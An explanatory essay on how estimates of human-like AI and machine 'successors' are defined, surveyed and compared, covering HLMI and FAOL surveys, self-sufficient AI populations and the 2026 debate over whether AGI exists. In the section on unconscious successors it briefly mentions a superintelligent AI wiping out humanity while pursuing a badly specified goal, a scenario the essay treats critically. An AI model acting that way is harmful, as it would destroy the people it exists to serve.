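# How long until human-like artificial successors: how the estimates are made and compared

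## What is being estimated, and what an estimate has to state

An artificial successor is a machine mind, or a population of such minds, that could carry on from humanity. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to centuries from now, and some experts say it will never come. These views differ partly because people are estimating dates for different events, sometimes within a single text.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose preparing successors in case humanity faces extinction. They mean a slow threat, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, since a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build anything. Engineers would make humanoid robots that learn to imitate human beings. Some would copy particular people from their memories, character and habits, and others would combine traits typical of people in general. A machine-learning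 system would choose which traits to pass on. The robots need not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think that even robots without feelings would keep part of the value of a human world, and might restart life from chemical components.

Lavazza and Vilaça write that "we are a long way from being able to build" conscious copies of people, but that AI with cognitive abilities far above ours is "perhaps not that far off in time". They add in a footnote that truly energy self-sufficient AI is also far off, unless it can produce high-performance robots for itself. They give no year for any of these. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to one critic, they explain that they want machines with human-like dispositions and are not proposing to upload minds.

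The date to estimate depends on what one wants a successor for. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that a world of unconscious machines would hold much value, and suggests reading the proposal as a case for developing conscious AI. Readers who agree need a date for machine consciousness. The original proposal doesn't require that date, but it does require one for machines that can keep themselves running, because no people would be left to maintain them. In reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) describes the robots as an insurance policy to develop alongside efforts to prevent extinction.

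### Machine descendants before 2024

Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that machines might eventually supplant humans as the dominant species. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its modern form in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), and the book's publisher describes it as offering a glimpse of a world shared with "our artificial progeny". Moravec wrote that the takeover would be complete once machines could "handle their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gave a timetable of four robot generations, each lasting about a decade, with the human-scale generation arriving in 2030–2040.

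In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argued that human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He reasoned that most of what shapes human behaviour now passes down through culture rather than DNA, and that AIs we build to share our world take on that culture and pass it to the AIs they help to build. On this view, a successor does not need to be conscious or resemble any particular person. The idea still has adherents in the industry. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley host who congratulated a table of AI workers on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

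### The event

A usable estimate states the event, the probability attached to the year, who made the estimate and when, what it assumes, and whether it allows for the event never happening.

The event is harder to define than it seems, even before anyone decides how closely the machine must resemble a person. In a 2016 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser started with a loose definition, a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, and turned it into a test. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone interested in the job market might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and the same cost as a human worker. Existing forecasts rarely gave this much detail,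 and Muehlhauser could not see how to combine them.

Estimates that use the same term may refer to different events. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which polled experts in 2012 and 2013, defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) loosely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used the same term for a stricter standard, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even specialists confuse the two definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, at one point attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to Grace and colleagues' result.

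Sarma and colleagues draw a distinction that every estimate should reflect. A system with some capability may exist, probably inside the company that built it, well before people use it widely, and wide use may come well before anyone can measure an effect on productivity or jobs. So if a computer scientist forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) by 2030, and an economist expects no major effect on labour until 2045, both may be correct.

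Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, argues that the event being forecast doesn't always need a precise definition. Hikers can plan for a cloud around a distant mountain, even though none of them will be able to say at which step they entered it. Vagueness causes more trouble when the event is near, and Ord thinks AGI is already close enough for people to dispute whether it has arrived, since a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems qualify. His defence of vague terms works better for a forecast of 2070 than for one of 2028, because people may still be disputing whether the event has happened after 2028 has passed.

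### The probability attached to the year

A year given without explanation can be a forecaster's most likely year, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened (the median), or the setting of a story. The year in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, has been taken in all these ways. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication that median had moved later, though the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Newspapers reported 2027 as a confident prediction, and the team corrected them in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

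The most likely year for an event can be one by which it probably won't have happened. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's distribution for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

What removes the ambiguity is a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) supplies a small one. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, and the median answers for the creation of one were:

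| By the end of the wait in | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |

Each figure is a median across respondents, so perhaps nobody held exactly these views, but suppose one person did. That person's chance of a first digital mind between 2030 and 2040 is the difference between the rows for those years, 20%. Their median is the year at which the curve reaches 50%, here 2050. Other percentiles are defined the same way, so 2030 is the 20th percentile and 2040 is the 40th. The remaining 50% covers every year after 2050 and "never".

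A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the supposition that another holds. Suppose 2040 passes without a digital mind. The 40% that lay before that date has gone, 60% remains, and 10 points of the 60 fall between 2040 and 2050:

(50% − 40%) ÷ (100% − 40%) ≈ 17%

As of 2025, the same decade had a probability of only 10%. The median also moves later. Half of the remaining 60 points is 30, and adding that to the 40 points already passed puts the new median where the old curve reaches 70%, some time after 2050. A forecaster's central estimate may therefore move later for this reason alone as years pass without the event.

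### Assumptions, and "never"

Müller and Bostrom, like Grace and colleagues, told respondents to assume that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues' headline result, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, is therefore conditional. An unconditional figure also requires the probability of such disruption and the chance of HLMI by 2047 if it occurs. If, for illustration, science has an 80% chance of continuing without major disruption, and the chance of HLMI by 2047 is 20% otherwise, the unconditional chance is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%, which puts the median later than 2047.

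A world war clearly counts as disruption. A deliberate halt is harder to classify, because the wording does not mention one and respondents may disagree about whether it would be negative. Muehlhauser's list of events that could upset a forecast includes both societal collapse and a reluctance to proceed with AI, for instance over safety. An estimate should state which of these events it excludes.

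The usual condition, that science continues undisturbed, fits Lavazza and Vilaça's purpose badly. They want successors for a world of runaway climate change or uncontrollable epidemics, which is close to the world that the survey researchers asked people to set aside. A date estimated on that condition may be too early for laboratories working through a collapse, or it could be too late if governments spent heavily on the project. The survey doesn't show which is more likely.

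Other conditional estimates count years from an event whose date is unknown. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence far beyond every human in most professions would follow within 30 years. The median answer was 75%. Their median date for HLMI was 2040, which gives only an even chance that the 30 years would have begun by then, so the two figures can't be combined into a 75% chance by 2070.

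Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never". Of their 170 respondents, 7 did so at the 50% level and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% level. Someone who names a year for 50% but answers "never" for 90% has a coherent view: the probability rises past 50% and then levels off below 90%, because the project may fail for good. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so the median year they report for a 90% chance, 2075, describes only people who named a year. Counting the other 28 as later than any date could only make the median later. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that always approaches 100% over time, so it cannot represent a respondent's belief that the project may never succeed.

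### Who made the estimate, and when

An estimate needs to state when it was made, because forecasters change their minds, sometimes by decades. According to the AI Futures Project's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020, 2027 from late 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026.

Attributing an estimate to the wrong forecaster also misleads readers. Several newspapers reported the default forecast on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, but it was based on Lifland's settings. Lifland's own median in January 2026 was January 2035, four years later than Kokotajlo's. Estimates also differ between groups. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 2050 among the most-cited AI authors.

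All six items are easy to lose in ordinary prose. Hanson wrote in 2023 that AIs were "at least decades" from being able to replace people on most job tasks. Here is that remark beside Lavazza and Vilaça's and the survey result:

| | Hanson | Lavazza and Vilaça | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI can replace people on most of today's job tasks | AI with cognitive abilities far above people's | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
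| Year and probability | "At least decades"; no probability | "Perhaps not that far off"; no probability | 2047; 50% |
| When | 2023 | 2023–2024 | Autumn 2023 |
| Who | An economist and former AI researcher | Two academics, in a philosophy journal | 1,714 AI researchers |
| Assumptions | Long-run trends continue (implied) | Unstated | No major negative disruption to science |
| Room for "never" | Unstated | Unstated | None in the fitted curves |

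Hanson's estimate of "at least decades" could mean that human-like artificial successors are almost certain not to arrive before 2043, or that the best guess is 2060 with a fair chance of a much earlier arrival. Someone planning for the 2030s would act differently depending on which Hanson meant, and the phrase is too vague to tell which arrival year would prove the estimate wrong.

An estimate given as a number of years also has to state the year it counts from. The survey's 2047 was 24 years away in 2023. Anyone who repeats "24 years" in December 2026 moves the date to 2050, though no respondent has changed an answer; 2047 is now 21 years away. According to the blurb for *Mind Children*, Moravec expected human equivalence in machines "within forty years", which means by 2028 when counted from 1988.

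The same record of forecasts can look quite different when stated in years from now than when stated in calendar years. Müller and Bostrom remark that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever one asks. The distance in such a forecast stays the same, while the predicted date moves a year later every year. In the surveys that Grace and colleagues ran, the 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so the distance shrank from 45 years to 38 although the date moved by only one year. The drop to 2047 in the 2023 survey was a real revision. The meanings of "short" and "long" also change over time. Ord, citing an essay by Helen Toner, notes that 10 to 20 years counted as a short timeline before ChatGPT, whereas many who now expect human-level AI in that time are considered to have long timelines.

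## Choosing what counts as human-like

Five events could count as the arrival of a human-like successor. Machines could do all the work people do, behave as people behave, have experiences, reproduce the organisation of a human brain, or keep their own population going without us. Any of these could happen decades before or after the others, so an estimator has to pick one before picking a year.

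### Doing every task or every job

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about two versions of this standard. HLMI exists once "unaided machines" can do every task both "better and more cheaply" than people can. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than the people now employed in it. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

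Small changes to this wording would move the date a long way. "Unaided" excludes teams of people and machines. If software drafts every diagnosis in a hospital and a doctor corrects one in fifty, the pair may outperform any doctor alone, but diagnosis still fails the test. "Better and more cheaply" requires both, so a machine that does better work than an accountant but costs more doesn't count. It would count under Muehlhauser's much looser cost limit. The price clause also makes the date depend on wages and electricity prices, so machines could meet the definition in a year when they hadn't become more capable.

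"Every" is the strictest word in the definition of HLMI, because one hard-to-automate task is enough to postpone it. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra quotes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, requires systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The digital minds survey defines AGI as matching or beating people at almost all economically valuable tasks. Machines that outperformed people at 60% of paid work would therefore meet OpenAI's threshold on this count, but neither of the others. HLMI is more lenient in another respect, since it refers to "machines" in the plural. A thousand specialised devices, none able to do another's job, would satisfy it, whereas AGI usually means one general system.

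Asking when machines could do the work gives an earlier date than asking when they will actually be doing it. When Grace and colleagues asked about single tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do the task within a year if it chose to. They gave no such period for HLMI, so respondents had to supply their own. FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, so a machine that nobody has built can count. Labour statistics would not show that this milestone had been reached.

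Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues dated high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) about seventy years apart, although the two should arrive at nearly the same time. Grace and colleagues reason that an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can already do every job, or nearly every job.

Nobody could test every task, so evidence that machines meet this standard would have to come from samples. Muehlhauser's list of occupations makes sampling possible, since testers could draw jobs at random, have machines compete with workers, and count how often the workers win. A long run of losses for the workers would make it more likely that machines have reached HLMI but wouldn't prove it, because a single clear win for the workers would refute the claim.

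### Behaving like a person

A machine meets this standard if people who interact with it in a stated medium for a stated time can't tell it from a human. If the machine is a copy of a particular person, the judges must have known that person. Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game used typed conversation. At least one machine has passed in typed conversation with strangers. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

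A longer or better-designed test might give a different result. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus recall that the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. They also describe a closer comparison, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement or lower their confidence, while the models stayed confident. An interrogator who knew this could use it to tell the models from people.

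A machine that can do what people do may still not behave like a person. If it multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly, people can tell it is a machine. Lavazza and Vilaça's robots, which are meant to imitate people, would also have to pass as human while there are still people alive to judge them.

### Having subjective experience

*Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, defines a digital mind as "any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience (phenomenal consciousness)". This definition includes brain simulations as well as AI, but excludes systems without that capacity, even if they have other morally important ones. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to consider only digital minds that were created by a civilisation from Earth and had "welfare capacity at least roughly as high as that of a typical human".

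Welfare capacity is how well or badly life can go for a being. A computer with faint, insect-like experience would be a digital mind under the definition but would not meet the condition, so the date for the restricted event can't be earlier than the date for machine experience of any kind. The survey's summary gives only the short definition and omits the condition, so anyone who quotes the median answer of 50% by 2050 from it will probably describe a broader event than the one respondents considered. One respondent remarked that excluding minds with less capacity had lowered the estimated probability that digital minds' combined welfare capacity would exceed various totals by a given year.

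There is no agreed test for whether a system meets this standard. What a system says about itself won't settle the question, because respondents expected some systems without experience to claim they have it and some digital minds to deny having it. Researchers can look for indicators drawn from theories of consciousness, but those theories conflict on whether a computer could have experiences at all.

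### Reproducing the organisation of a human brain

Caviola and Saad, citing earlier work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describe a whole brain emulation as a simulation that copies the causes and effects inside a brain "at a relevant level of grain". The level chosen affects the estimated date, because an emulation that needs only the wiring between neurons is a much smaller project than one that needs the chemistry inside each synapse. A forecast that doesn't specify the level could be for either.

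To show that a brain emulation had succeeded, researchers would have to compare its internal activity with recordings from the person's brain, and its behaviour with the person's. A machine that produced the same behaviour through different internal activity would fail this standard.

### Sustaining a population without people

At the start of 2026, Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population as the standard because "AGI" had become too easy to water down. Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. In 1988, Moravec set much the same condition for a machine takeover.

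According to Cotra, robots would have to maintain the power stations and the buildings that house the chips. The AIs might at first make room for more copies by writing more efficient code, but eventually they would need more hardware, which means mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips and building new sources of power. To survive indefinitely, the population would also have to find substitutes when raw materials ran short and protect itself against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

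This standard concerns what people have installed as well as what AI can do. The population would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the power stations, even if AI could run them. No one will perform the decisive experiment, so the evidence would have to come from an audit listing every step in the supply chain that people still carry out. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody knows how easily the few remaining human workers could be replaced. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree about whether such a population is nearly imminent or may never exist.

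### Which standards imply which

Machines that could do every task could also run their own supply chain, including mining quartz and repairing power stations. But HLMI can be reached before anyone deploys the machines, while a self-sufficient population needs its robots in place when people die. Cotra thinks the AI industry would close most of this gap within a couple of years. Self-sufficiency doesn't require HLMI. A self-sufficient population could be slower and more expensive than human workers at everything, because it would have no human workers to compete with, and it would never need to cut hair or teach children.

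A faithful emulation with a suitable body would, by definition, behave as the original did. It could not do every task, since no single person can. Whether it would have experiences depends on whether the right kind of computation is enough for experience, a view called computational functionalism. Caviola and Saad's respondents judged brain simulations the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, though at least one respondent thought computational functionalism was probably false.

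Meeting the task standard and having experiences are independent unless one adds a premise linking them. A digital mind might be unable to hold any job, and the definition of HLMI doesn't mention experience. One argument in the survey was that intelligence above a certain level brings consciousness by default. Anyone who uses a forecast of HLMI as a forecast of conscious machines is assuming this or something close to it.

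### Four hard cases

The table applies the standards to four systems. The first is real and the others are imaginary.

| | All tasks or jobs | Behaves like a person | Experience | Brain organisation | Needs no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that helps prove a great theorem but can't load a washing machine | No | In text, perhaps | Unknown | No | No |
| Perfect behavioural double without experience | Only what the original could do | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Not on its own |
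| Emulation that runs a thousand times too slowly | No | Only for very patient judges | Disputed | Yes | No |
| AI that does every office job and relies on factories run by people | No | Not necessarily | Unknown | No | No |

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The day after the announcement, users and developers of the proof-checking language Lean certified all 17 million lines of the proof as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

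That same month the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis let language models control a simulated humanoid robot (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Every model practised ten tasks five times each, kept the notes and code it had written, and then tried each task in ten new scenes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 of its 100 attempts, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in 61. All the models could walk the robot to a goal, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But they got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

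HLMI requires machines to do every task, but it concerns what is feasible for machines in general, so the laundry result rules it out only if no laboratory could build a machine that does laundry better and more cheaply than a person. The proof doesn't show what a machine can do unaided, because Alpöge worked with Claude. Together, the two results make it hard to treat "human-level" as a single level of ability. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected machines to fold laundry long before they solved a Millennium Prize problem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

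The slow emulation shows how much speed matters. An hour's conversation with it would take nearly six weeks, and a forty-year career would take 40,000 years. Although it reproduces a brain's organisation perfectly, it would be useless as a worker. It would also struggle as a successor, because its hardware would wear out long before it had decided how to repair it. Faster computers could change these judgements without any new discovery about the brain.

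The office AI meets the Wikipedia definition of AGI that Cotra quotes, which requires human ability "across virtually all cognitive tasks". It might also meet OpenAI's definition, if office work makes up most of the economy's value. Its arrival would matter more than self-sufficiency to anyone studying the job market. It would not serve Lavazza and Vilaça's purpose, because it would stop working when the power went out.

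### The claim that human-level AI is already here

Some people think the date has passed. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* predicted that people would one day recognise the leading models of its time as the first true AGI, much as they now recognise ENIAC, completed in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The version of this claim that drew the most replies appeared in *Nature* on 2 February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, argued there that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard.

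They define general intelligence as breadth (ability in many domains) combined with depth (strong performance within them). As Johnson explains, they do not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these. They set out three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nine months later, is a candidate for the third.

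We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, because the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They don't require speed or profitability either, which they regard as possible products of intelligence. On that view, the slow emulation is as intelligent as the person it copies.

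Philosophers replied the same day under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin imagined a look-up table large enough to hold a good response to every possible typed input. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence, and its behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence when engineers built it to produce human-sounding text. Maudlin's example refutes the idea that intelligence is just the right behaviour, but it doesn't affect the task standard, because a look-up table that did every job would still put people out of work.

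*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature*, makes a similar argument. Vannacci says that we have no rival explanation for human intelligent behaviour, whereas we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, which is enough to explain their behaviour. To establish AGI, Vannacci would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain. This test is too strict, because an emulation would fail it, since its makers would know how it worked, and people would fail it too if neuroscience were complete.

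Other critics objected to the definition. Daniel Story noted at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues began with a system able to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then dismissed the tasks that need a body. Kenny Easwaran suggested that intelligence, as Turing understood it, probably includes acting fast enough for the circumstances, which would count against the slow emulation. Will Conner thought Chen and colleagues had dismissed agency too quickly when they compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which might count as intelligent even though it answers only when asked. His objection is serious for a successor, because a system that only answers questions couldn't carry on once there were no people left to ask them.

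Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI has historically meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that good benchmark scores don't establish it. They discount AI proofs of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity. That argument is less convincing now, since it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do, and the definition of HLMI deliberately excludes adoption. Their observation that models rely on people to set tasks and check results is a stronger objection, because HLMI is defined in terms of "unaided" machines.

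Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, called the *Nature* piece "rather excellent" and largely agreed with it, but added a qualifier in the title to mark how uneven this intelligence is. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, because Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were interchangeable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the study of human test scores already has a definition of general intelligence. The debate about machines has gone on largely without it.

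At the other extreme, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. The weak point is the premise that matching a mind requires modelling it. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* piece, remarks that engineers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI, says the dominant opinion is that AGI doesn't exist yet. If so, most researchers hold neither extreme view.

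Estimators risk changing their threshold for human-like AI partway through a forecast. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast about panellists who had accepted a very demanding definition of AGI and expected it within five years, but also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When Cotra asked how both could be true, they fell back on saying that we more or less have AGI already, so their five-year forecast had been for a much easier event than the definition described.

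### Whether successors without experience would preserve what matters

Lavazza and Vilaça disagree with their critic Erler about the behavioural double. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* Erler first makes the strongest case for unconscious successors, which he calls "AI zombies". On one well-known theory, a person survives as long as a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires links the earlier self to the later one. If those mental states can be defined by what they do, without reference to how they feel, a machine without experience could continue the chain. People might then outlive humanity as unconscious machines. They could benefit from surviving this way if knowledge, virtue, relationships and the satisfaction of desires are good for someone who feels nothing.

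Erler finds these assumptions unpersuasive and adds an objection that applies even if they hold. He thinks few of us would want to live many more years in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of everything we did, even if we acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. The same doubt applies to successors that are not us at all. A world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each surpassing all earlier achievements in its own field with no conscious observer, might contain little of value.

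The sleepwalking example tests whether we would want such a life for ourselves, but Lavazza and Vilaça compare unconscious successors with no successors. Someone could refuse the sleepwalking years and still prefer a world with libraries and working robots to an empty one. Erler's objection is stronger as a point about cost, since money spent on successors could go towards preventing extinction instead, and a small benefit may not justify the spending.

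Erler also shows why ability alone is a poor standard for a successor. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a superintelligent AI that wiped out humanity might be a reasonably satisfactory heir. Erler replies that in the usual scenarios such a system is an unconscious tool pursuing a badly specified goal, and that there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities they want to pass on. It could meet the task standard and sustain itself without people while preserving almost nothing that Lavazza and Vilaça hoped to save.

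## Asking experts: samples, questions and answers

Most published dates for human-level AI come from asking people. Survey designers choose whom to ask, which event to ask about, and whether respondents give years or probabilities. Each choice can move the resulting date by ten years or more.

### Whom to ask

Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. They received 170 replies. Of the 111 AGI conference participants, 72 replied, compared with 29 of the 100 most-cited authors and 26 of the 250 Greek researchers, so 42% of the replies came from people who had chosen to attend a meeting about AGI. Their median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2040, the same as for the whole sample. Müller and Bostrom summarised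 the result as an even chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, surveys people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year, which avoids having to judge who is an expert. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it used six venues and wrote to every author whose address it could find. Other researchers can check and repeat this selection rule, but it equates expertise with recent publication. It therefore includes a doctoral student with one co-authored paper but excludes an engineer who trains the largest models at a company that no longer publishes.

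The Forecasting Research Institute picks its experts individually. Since June 2025, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting mostly geopolitical events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts in the first three waves wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. By comparison, AI Impacts' questionnaire takes about 16 minutes.

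A panel also lets researchers ask the same people again, so a change in the average can't come from a change in who answered. In both LEAP's first wave and its eighth, nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated on a ten-level scale how important AI would be by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI Impacts draws a new sample for every round, so it has to check whether the new respondents resemble the old ones.

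People who work close to the technology expect faster progress than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with US adults. Among the staff, 91% thought AI was likely to make a Nobel-level discovery before the end of the decade, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI could take over at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. Part of this second gap may reflect real differences between their jobs, since AI is already better at writing software than at nursing or plumbing.

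*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Nearly all expected AI agents to get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that explosive growth would follow. A survey of mostly academics will therefore probably produce a later date than a survey of mostly company staff.

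### Which event to ask about

The surveys of AI researchers have used several versions of human-level AI. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 of the 2,652 they contacted took part. Their *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 50% chance by 2060 that machines will be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts has kept its wording almost unchanged since 2016, which makes its rounds easier to compare with each other:

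| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 round ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, but the journal version by Grace and colleagues did not appear until October 2025, so citing it as a 2025 forecast makes the answers seem two years more recent than they are. Adding four venues does not explain why the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier, because authors from the new venues and from the two original ones gave HLMI dates only about three months apart.

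Dates for nearer events moved much less than dates for distant general abilities, even though the year between the 2022 and 2023 rounds brought fast progress, including the launch of ChatGPT. Across 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the 50% year moved earlier by an average of one year, though for eleven of the tasks it moved later.

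*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which supersedes the 2023 round as its latest. The paper's full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Seventy years between two descriptions of the same event

In the 2023 survey, the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart, although the two events should nearly coincide. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three rounds above.

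The seventy-year difference must come from the questions, because Grace and colleagues assigned people to one or the other at random. They received 1,714 usable answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, and chance differences between groups of that size would not produce so large a gap.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they offer several possible explanations. If the two descriptions refer to the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the difference in wording changed the answers. Respondents may instead see tasks and jobs as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The questionnaire also differed between the two groups, because only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, and only the FAOL question came after a series of questions about particular occupations.

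The missing assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap. People answering about FAOL could allow for wars, economic collapse or a political halt to AI. A halt is plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the probability of disruption would have to be very large to explain the gap. Suppose the chance of full automation by 2116 is 80% if science continues undisturbed and zero otherwise. Respondents would then need to put the probability of disruption at 37.5% to bring the overall chance down to 50%, because 0.625 × 80% = 50%.

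The occupation questions are a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and dated that too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who reads a one-sentence definition. The respondents, who were AI researchers, often named work like their own. Computer and mathematical occupations received the most answers, 91, ahead of scientists with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

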